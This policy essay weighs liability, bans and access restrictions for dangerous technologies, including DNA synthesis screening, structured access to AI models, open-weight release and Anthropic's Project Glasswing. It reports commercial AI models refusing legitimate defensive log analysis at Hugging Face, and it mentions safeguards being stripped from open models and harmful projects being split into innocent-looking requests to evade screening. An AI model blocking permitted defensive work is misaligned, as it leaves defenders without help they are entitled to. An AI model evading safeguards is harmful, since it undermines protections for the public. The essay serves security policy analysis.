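Making developers pay for harm can replace a ban if somebody can estimate the harm reasonably well and collect the money from everyone who might cause it. Ordinary pollution often meets these conditions. So does an accidental leak of an animal disease, provided that the law does not require proof of negligence and the laboratory has insurance. Liability is enough when developers can pay for the harm and victims can trace it to them, and officials then do not have to predict the risk. If developers are too poor to pay, compulsory insurance or a tax in advance can replace liability. Only the tax works for harms that cannot be traced or that would leave no court to hear a claim.

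Developers charged accurately for the harm they cause would still compete for the prize. That is why, in Gan's model, laboratories that took full account of the harm to one another still ran a much higher risk than they would under a common rule. To remove the incentive to race, the charge would also have to cover the rival's loss of the prize.

Governments can also develop dangerous technologies themselves, and no world tax office or court can make them pay. If one country charges its own developers, foreign developers remain free to continue, and in a race the charge may help them win.

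Making developers pay works least well when a technology spreads beyond its developer. A company can pay for the harm that its own use is likely to do, but anyone who copies the design can cause new harm. Some of these people will be too poor to pay, too well hidden to tax, or intent on causing harm. Charging the original developer for all this would require estimating what strangers will do for years to come, and once the design is public, raising the charge would not undo its release.

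## The argument for restricting access

If a charge would not stop people from misusing a dangerous technology, a government can try to keep the technology away from them. An *access restriction* is a rule or practice that lets only some actors have a technology, its inputs or its details, such as a law that lets only licensed firms buy explosives. Actors who have the technology under the restriction are *insiders*, and the rest are *outsiders*.

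The argument for restricting access to a dangerous technology has five premises:

1. Voluntary restraint will fail.
2. The danger grows with the number of actors who hold the technology.
3. The prospect of paying for the harm afterwards will not deter enough of them.
4. Somebody can control an input, skill or artefact that the technology requires.
5. The insiders will be safer than the outsiders would have been.

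### Two developers instead of ten

In the ten-actor example, an actor gains 3 by developing the technology, and each of the ten loses 1 whenever any actor develops it. Suppose a rule allows only two of them to develop it.

| Outcome | Each of the two insiders | Each of the eight outsiders | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, so all ten develop | 3 − 10 = −7 | 3 − 10 = −7 | −70 |
| Only the two insiders develop | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 | −14 |
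| Nobody develops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All ten actors prefer the restriction to having no limit, but they disagree about a full ban, which would lower the payoff of each of the two insiders by 1 and raise that of each of the eight outsiders by 2. The insiders could not compensate the outsiders enough to accept the restriction instead, because compared with a ban it gives the insiders only 2 in total and leaves the outsiders 16 worse off.

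An insider also has a reason to keep the group small. It would get 2 as the only developer but 0 if there were three, no more than under a ban. Each outsider could gain 2 by breaking the rule and developing the technology. A restriction therefore needs enforcement as much as a ban does, and enforcing it may be harder because others can steal or buy what the insiders have.

These results assume that each development adds to the harm. If one development did as much harm as ten, every actor would get 2 without a limit on developers. Admitting only two developers would leave the insiders at 2 and lower the outsiders to −1, because the outsiders would lose a benefit of 3 without becoming any safer.

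### Why restraint and payment may not be enough

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to any sequence they request. They use it to study diseases and develop medicines, but a terrorist could use it to make a virus. *Screening* means checking whether an order contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and each company could choose whether to use it.

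Many American suppliers chose to screen. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reports that some suppliers in the United States and many abroad skipped screening to save money, which gave them an advantage over more careful competitors. A terrorist needs only one supplier that does not screen, so screening is close to a weakest-link good.

Voluntary restraint sometimes works. Biologists gave up work on mirror life without a law requiring it, and a firm may slow down if it expects its rivals to do the same. The premise that voluntary restraint will fail is most convincing when a single exception can do most of the damage. If each actor adds a small, separate harm, restraint by eight out of ten still prevents much of the harm.

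Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to want a rule that binds their competitors. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter asking Congress for such a rule. Its signatories include the heads of American synthetic DNA companies and of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

Liability cannot deter people who have no assets to seize or who are willing to die in an attack. Suppliers are easier to deter, since they have assets and want to stay in business. If a DNA company had to compensate the victims of any attack carried out with its products, it would have a reason to screen its customers even without a screening law. Liability would then lead suppliers to restrict access, rather than serve as an alternative to restricting it. This would work only if investigators could trace the DNA to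 the company. Even then, no supplier could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the strongest general case for controlling who can use dangerous technologies. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes humanity's not having drawn one yet to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented.

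Nuclear weapons could have been easy to make. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could close every physics department, but people would wonder why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It also could not remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, they could destroy many cities.

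Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves away from its present condition, in which states have limited ability to prevent crimes and solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

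Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. The last column of the table applies his categories to access restrictions.

| Kind | Who causes the devastation | Bostrom's example | Would restricting access help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A few people who want to destroy | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes, if the technology requires something scarce |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors with an incentive to attack | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Not much, if those actors are the insiders |
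| Type 2b | Very many people who each gain a little | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Not much, because most users add to the harm |
| Type 0 | Anyone, by accident | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Only if the insiders find the danger in time |

Access restrictions suit technologies that a few people could misuse to cause a disaster and that most people would use harmlessly or not at all. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so brought great harm to themselves. No fine or prison sentence will deter all of them, so safety depends on preventing them from getting the means.

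Access restrictions are poorly suited to technologies that many people are each tempted to use a little. Bostrom suspects that half the world's population might do something slightly harmful to save less than 1% of their annual income. A restriction would then have to exclude billions of ordinary people from something they want. A tax or a common limit suits this case better, because people who act for a small gain will usually stop when the gain disappears. In the ten-actor example, all ten are tempted, which is why the two-insider rule does better than no limit but much worse than universal restraint.

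Bostrom regards access restrictions as only partial protection. They can't help when the ingredients are everywhere, as in the glass-and-battery story. For that case he considers surveillance thorough enough for the police to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. In his illustration, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI systems analyse the recordings in real time. He also thinks the world would need much stronger global governance to deal with dangerous incentives among states. Access restrictions may still provide time to prepare. If a new biological technique at first required specialists and a particular type of laboratory, vetting the staff of those laboratories could reduce the danger for several years.

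### How much danger each holder adds

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, the chance that a group contains at least one such person is 0.1% for 1,000 people, about 10% for 100,000 and almost 100% for ten million. ARI, a campaign group, estimates in its briefing *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026) that about 100,000 people can already engineer pandemic viruses, and warns that advances in AI could greatly increase that number.

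That estimate is hard to check, and people with such skills are not a random sample of humanity. They have spent years in training and usually work alongside colleagues who might notice something wrong. The economist Matt Clancy argues that advanced research's need for large teams of specialists has helped keep technology beneficial, because someone planning harm has to recruit them in secret, while someone with good intentions can recruit openly. He worries that AI could remove this protection by letting individuals or small groups do work that used to require a large team.

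A restriction may have to be drastic to reduce the risk much. Suppose nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. The number could be anywhere from one to a million, and each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely to contain it. If 1,000 destructive people can get the technology, the chance of devastation is 50%. Cutting their number to 500 lowers the chance only to 45%, and cutting it to ten lowers the chance to 17%. By similar reasoning, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type 1 technologies by perhaps 5% or 10%.

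The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared how many people different weapons could theoretically kill per dollar and found nuclear bombs roughly equal to the AK-47 rifle. Heavier weapons also need large support teams.

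This is a good reason to distrust claims that the danger has been rising for centuries, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that would do the work of the support team, which is the change that worries Clancy. Hanson's broader complaint, that reasoning from extreme cases tends to produce bad policy, is harder to answer. He thinks anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. Bostrom acknowledges that he says almost nothing in his paper about the downsides of surveillance and global governance, which a full evaluation would have to include.

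Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. If enforcing a restriction halved the number of people with access from 100,000 to 50,000, but its harshness raised the destructive share from one in a million to three in a million, the expected number of destructive people with access would rise from 0.1 to 0.15. The novel is not evidence of how large the effect is, but the argument is a reason to prefer restrictions that need little surveillance of ordinary people.

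Ćirković also objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor, because inventors do not draw technologies at random. He proposes mapping how technologies depend on one another, so that governments can identify dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. A good map would allow narrower, less burdensome access restrictions, but it would be most likely to miss the unexpected discoveries that worry Bostrom most.

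A broad restriction could even prolong the danger. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which economic growth makes the world more dangerous at first, but also makes people rich enough to spend heavily on safety. For example, if slow growth kept the annual chance of catastrophe at 1% for 50 years, the total risk would be 39%. If faster growth raised the annual chance to 1.5% but ended the dangerous period after 20 years, the total would be 26%. This objection applies to restrictions that hold back the whole economy, but it is weak against a rule that stops people from buying parts of the smallpox virus.

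### What a restriction can control

Knowledge is the hardest thing to restrict because people can easily copy it and others can rediscover it. When the physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop colleagues from publishing work on nuclear chain reactions, he had to explain the danger to persuade them, and explaining it would spread the idea. Even classified designs leak. According to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all enrich uranium with centrifuges based on technology taken illicitly from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium.

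Materials are easier to control when they are scarce and inspectors can measure them. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb. Outside a reactor, the amount of each uranium or plutonium isotope stays the same, so inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. Acton estimates that even with stolen designs, a country would have to spend at least a few hundred million dollars to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale. So the success of countries that used Urenco's technology shows that leaked knowledge can weaken a restriction without making the weapon available to everyone.

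Suppliers can limit what users learn from equipment and what they do with it. Urenco's centrifuges run in American and French plants under a "black box" arrangement that stops the operators from learning classified details of the design, so they can enrich uranium but cannot easily copy the machines. A manufacturer can also build a machine that will not perform certain jobs, although a skilled owner may be able to bypass the restriction.

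Finally, the insiders can keep the technology and let outsiders use it through a supervised service. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone else, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. In the two-insider example, each outsider ends at −2 without such a service. A service that was worth 2.5 to each outsider and added no harm would raise this to 0.5, and the outsiders would then prefer the restriction to a ban. If the insiders charged more than 0.5 for it, the outsiders would want the ban again.

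Each kind of control depends on outsiders lacking a good substitute for what it restricts. An outsider who cannot buy a material may be able to make it, and one who cannot use a service may find a less careful provider. A restriction that works today can therefore fail once the equipment needed to get around it becomes cheaper.

### DNA synthesis screening

Supporters of screening regard synthetic DNA as an unusually good point of control. Anyone building a virus from its published sequence needs the DNA, and most laboratories find it easier to order DNA than to make it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate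 customers to still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

Supporters of restricting access also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and nine in ten of those recognise a dangerous one. A buyer who picks a supplier at random fails 72% of the time and risks being reported to the police, but a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid both by ordering from one of them.

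The US government has mostly used research funding to encourage screening. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes an April 2024 framework that required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement, a national policy called NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027.

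NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy under which researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that such a system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

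The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them can still save money by not screening, so the policy reduces the competitive problem of the voluntary system but does not eliminate it. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives three scientists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but pointed out that attackers might evade it by splitting an order into pieces too short to be checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use, and that people can modify existing DNA without synthesising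 it from scratch. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural epidemics and attacks.

Congress could extend the rules to every supplier. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations on synthesis security. NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate and House screening bills and pass the result early in its next term. As of November 2026, neither bill had become law.

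An American law would not bind a foreign supplier that sells only to foreign customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to partly substitute for a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to screen. This resembles the trade restrictions of the Montreal Protocol. Market access gives a supplier a reason to screen only if its American sales are worth more than the screening costs. Hopkins also examines parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

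### Structured access to AI

In *Structured Access* (2022), the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed offering AI models as a supervised service. The developer keeps a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet and receive the results. If the developer published the weights instead, anybody could run the model on their own computer. Structured access is meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while letting people use the system for safe purposes.

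Shevlane argues that the developer has to control both how people use the system and whether they can modify or copy it. A limit on use achieves little if users can download the model and remove the limit. If the developer runs the model as a service, it can check who its customers are, refuse some requests, look for patterns of misuse and withdraw access. It can also tighten the rules when it discovers a new danger, whereas it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

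The difficulties resemble those of DNA screening. A user can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent and spread them over several services. Someone may steal a model's weights. If another developer publishes an equally capable model, a careful company's restrictions no longer keep that capability from anyone. Outside researchers might find faults that the developer has missed, but they may need deeper access than ordinary users have. The developer can grant this access, but it then decides who may investigate its own product.

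### Whether the insiders are safer

When harms add up, a restriction can be better than no limit even if the insiders are fairly dangerous, because the benefit comes from having fewer developers, whoever they are. In the two-insider example, each insider's development does 10 units of harm, and that figure would have to rise to 35 before the outsiders were no better off than with ten developers.

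How safely the insiders work matters much more when restricted access is compared with a ban. Each insider gains 3, so the group as a whole does better than under a ban only if each insider causes less than 3 units of harm. If careful work reduced the harm to 2, each insider would get 2.6 and each outsider −0.4. The insiders could then pay every outsider 0.5 and still gain, so nobody would prefer the ban.

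Officials can inspect two laboratories more thoroughly than ten, and they can choose the ones with the best safety records. In the earlier example of ten laboratories holding a pathogen, one careless laboratory raised the chance of a leak from 10% to 50%. Excluding only that laboratory would bring the chance back to 10%. Admitting two laboratories at random would include the careless one a fifth of the time, for an average risk of 18%. Choosing safe laboratories can therefore matter more than limiting their number.

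The insiders may be whoever developed the technology first, and being first is poor evidence that they were careful. In the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, a team could win by taking fewer precautions than its rivals. Restricting access to the winners of such a race might therefore admit the most reckless developers and exclude the careful ones. If two insiders kept competing, they would also be in the most dangerous version of Polborn's contest.

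Insiders may also influence the safety rules that apply to them. Hopkins lists *regulatory capture*, in which an industry steers its regulator towards its own interests, among the challenges for DNA screening. A large supplier that already screens would benefit from a requirement that was too expensive for small competitors, even if it stopped no attacks. A regulator could guard against this by testing insiders and applicants against the same safety standard, admitting any applicant that passed and removing any insider that failed.

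## Whom an access restriction delays

An access restriction delays only those who have no other way to get the technology. If a company withholds a powerful AI model, a foreign intelligence agency may steal it, buy access through an intermediary or use a similar model from another developer. The volunteers who maintain free software for hospitals and small firms can rarely do any of these things. The restriction could then delay people trying to repair that software more than people trying to break into it.

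The argument for restricting access depends on the assumption that restrictions mainly delay dangerous people. Computer security is a good test of that assumption because attackers and defenders want the same tools. An AI model that finds a flaw in a program helps attackers exploit the flaw and helps defenders fix it.

### Marginal risk

An AI model is *open* if its developer publishes the weights and *closed* if it does not. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask what has become the standard question about publishing weights, which is how much danger it adds to what people could already do. This added danger is the *marginal risk*. If a model gives harmful instructions that anyone could find just as easily in a library, its marginal risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues judged the research of the time insufficient to determine the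 marginal risk for misuses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

An access restriction delays different people as other models appear. In July 2026, tests by Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a later open model, GLM-5.3.

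AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic had introduced in June. Withholding a model of that standard now keeps little from anyone who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the best closed models are now more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Publishing their weights would add far more danger than publishing those of Claude Mythos 5.

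Developers who apply the test one release at a time can overlook the combined effect of many releases. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but ten releases raise the capability available to everyone by 63%.

Few people may be able to run a model that anyone can download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series. A government agency can afford these chips more easily than a small hospital can, so a release may greatly expand what the agency can do without helping the hospital.

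### Who finds a substitute first

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) considers the effect of withholding on three groups separately. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will put great effort into getting a capability. Casual misusers will use a harmful tool if it is easy to get but will not try hard to find one. Defenders are the many people and organisations that could use the model to protect software.

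A *substitute* is another model that is good enough for the task. Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders each find substitutes at a constant rate, λ. The share of a group that has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ. He sets λ at 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months. He chose these rates to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data.

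After one year of restriction, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders have a substitute. Everyone would have had the model if the developer had released it at the start. If full use of the model counts as 1, release therefore raises average capability at that date by 0.39 among adversaries and 0.50 among defenders. The restriction falls more disproportionately on defenders over time. After three years, it still excludes 12% of defenders but only 6% of adversaries.

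Commey also adds up the time that each group spends with the capability, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate of ρ a year, this access time comes to

λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

At his rate of ρ = 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access under the restriction and defenders get 1.90, compared with 2.86 for both if the developer releases the model immediately. The expression always rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access time on average than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. With these rates, a given defender still finds a substitute before a given adversary 42% of the time.

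Defenders might find substitutes faster than adversaries. A large software company can build its own tools or buy them legally, whereas a small criminal gang may have to wait for an open model. In one of Commey's examples, the substitution rate λ is 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, and after a year a release adds 0.22 to the defenders' capability and 0.82 to the adversaries'. Adversaries who find substitutes faster than defenders can still gain more from a release if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

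### Why faster adversaries do not settle the matter

Casual misusers have almost no substitutes under a restriction, so a release gives them nearly the full capability. Suppose a full unit of capability prevents 10 units of harm when defenders have it and causes 10 when sophisticated adversaries do. With Commey's rates, releasing the model prevents about 5.0 units of harm after a year and causes about 3.9 through sophisticated adversaries, a net gain of 1.1. If casual misusers would do another 2 units of harm with the model, the restriction is better for society, even though it gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders.

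Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that restricts access can still publish them later if the model proves harmless. This favours restriction when the developer knows little about what a new model can do.

Commey shows how quickly adversaries must find a substitute for a restricted model before release becomes the better choice. Suppose they would do 100 units of harm if they had the model from the start. Suppose also that release would otherwise do 25 units of net good, after subtracting the harm from casual misuse and from being unable to recall the model. The restriction is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than 25 units of harm. It prevents only the harm that adversaries would have done before finding a substitute, which is 100 × 0.35/(λ + 0.35), where λ is the rate at which they find one and 0.35 is Commey's discount rate. At λ = 0.95 this is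 27, so the restriction is slightly better. Once λ passes 1.05, release is better. But if release would do net harm even without these adversaries, no value of λ justifies it.

In the extreme case, an adversary already has an equivalent model, so restricting access does not delay that adversary but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The main remaining reasons to restrict access are then to prevent casual misuse and to keep the ability to withdraw the model.

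### Four release policies

Developers can do more than release a model or withhold it. Commey compares four policies by calculating which is best for society under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The calculations use a version of the theoretical model in which a large gap between adversaries and defenders does disproportionate harm.

| Policy | What the developer does | When it tends to be best | Share of combinations in which it is best |
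|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and decides who may use the model | Casual misuse would be severe, and adversaries find substitutes slowly | 18% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model early, then publishes the weights | Casual misuse would be fairly serious, but wide defensive use is valuable | 31% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with safeguards | Casual misuse would be moderate | 44% |
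| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards | Casual misuse would be very low | 7% |

The percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 8% of the combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32% when he widened them.

The amount of casual misuse affects the case for controlled access more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries does. Controlled access is best in 25% of the combinations in the quarter with the slowest adversaries and 13% in the quarter with the fastest. It is best in 2.5% of the combinations in the quarter with the least casual misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. A debate only about whether foreign governments will get the technology anyway therefore leaves out much of what should decide the policy.

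Safeguards can be useful even if experts can remove them. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries always remove them, while casual misusers often give up. He also assumes, as a starting point, that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective. If there is little misuse to deter, the loss to defenders can outweigh the benefit.

Safeguards on closed models can also obstruct defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 actions recorded during a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model that they ran on their own machines. Nobody measured how long the refusals delayed the work, and Commey warns against treating one incident as a controlled comparison. But the incident shows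 that a defender with an account for a closed model may still be unable to use it in an emergency.

### Giving defenders a head start

A *defender-first window* is a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. It gives them an advantage only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute for the model or the developer publishes the weights. Once defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write a correction, called a *patch*, and users have to install it.

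If defenders complete this work at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, the chance that a given defender finishes in time is

μ/(μ + λ) · [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)],

where λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, an average of about five months. With λ at 0.95, a six-month window succeeds 60% of the time and a one-year window 70%. A window that never closed would succeed only 72% of the time, because adversaries would sometimes find a substitute first.

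Slow defenders gain little from a longer window if adversaries are quick. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, defenders finish in time in 11% of cases, whether the window lasts one year or is permanent. Only faster patching would then help much. If defenders needed one month on average, they would finish in time in 75% of cases.

The formula covers only the defenders to whom the developer gives access. If they maintain only a small part of all software, the window could succeed for every one of them and still leave most software unprotected.

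### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic opened a window of this kind on 7 April 2026, when its *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It did not release the model to the public because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

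In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The roughly 200 partners were a tiny fraction of that number, but Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new ones, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. A patch from one partner could therefore protect many users who had no access to the model.

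Some partners worked quickly. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned many of these projects itself and reported flaws to the maintainers. The table compares the totals for 22 May, as copied by Openwall (2026), with those Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November.

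| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Anthropic's models had also found tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody had yet checked. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 others and judged 94% of them real.

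Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had offered three explanations in May: maintainers had had little time, some had issued patches without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Lack of time explained less by November, more than five months later. Even if all 629 known patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

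Meanwhile, other people were finding some of the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The number is small, but attackers can also find any flaw that well-meaning researchers can rediscover.

Other developers also caught up. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similar jump in cyber capability in the same month as Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model by November, about seven months after the restriction began. Adversaries able to steal a model or build their own may have needed less time, but nobody outside those groups knows whether they did.

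If adversaries needed an average of seven months, a defender who took two weeks to patch a flaw would finish first about 94% of the time, and one who took a year, 37% of the time. The window therefore probably gave large companies with security teams enough time to patch many of the flaws in their software. Most of the reported flaws in open-source software still had no known patch when a comparable open model appeared.

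This does not mean that Anthropic should have released the model in April. A release would have let more maintainers search for flaws, but they lacked time to check and fix them. It would also have given casual attackers a powerful tool while thousands of flaws were still unpatched. The record better supports paying people to fix software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can help partners find flaws and write patches, but they do not pay volunteers to review those patches.

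In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its strongest models with fewer automatic blocks. This could prevent delays like the one at Hugging Face if teams pass the vetting before an emergency. It also moves the programme closer to permanent controlled access and further from Commey's defender-first window, which ends when the weights are published.

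### When defenders need only a warning

Defenders do not always need the dangerous technology itself. HAWK was an experimental method for *digital signatures*, which let a computer check that a message is authentic. Its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break many of the signature methods now in use. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), they included researchers at Leiden and at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, and HAWK was a candidate for an American standard.

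HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found an attack that halved its effective key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

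Publishing the attack barely helped adversaries, because no deployed system used HAWK. Defenders had nothing to patch and only had to stop considering HAWK for future use. A few weeks' private notice was therefore enough, and publication let other experts check the result before anyone depended on HAWK.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and agreed to work with it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

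Withholding the methods hinders defenders little, because the remedy is to switch to the newer standards, which they can do without knowing how the attack works. Attackers would gain a great deal from the details. In Commey's terms, the findings are far more useful to adversaries than to defenders, so publishing them could be harmful even if adversaries would rediscover them faster than defenders could. Mythos Preview was different because maintainers needed either the model or its reports to learn which lines of code to fix.

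However, secrecy prevents independent experts from checking how serious the weaknesses are, so organisations have to decide how quickly to switch on the word of two companies and a few governments. The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery after the United States briefed it. This gives the public some assurance, although the evidence remains secret.

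How long secrecy delays adversaries is also uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the switch of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, but the rest of the internet may take longer. If adversaries need four years on average to make the same discovery, an organisation that needs two years on average to switch has about a 67% chance of switching before they do. If adversaries need only one year, the chance falls to 33%. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the shorter time is possible.

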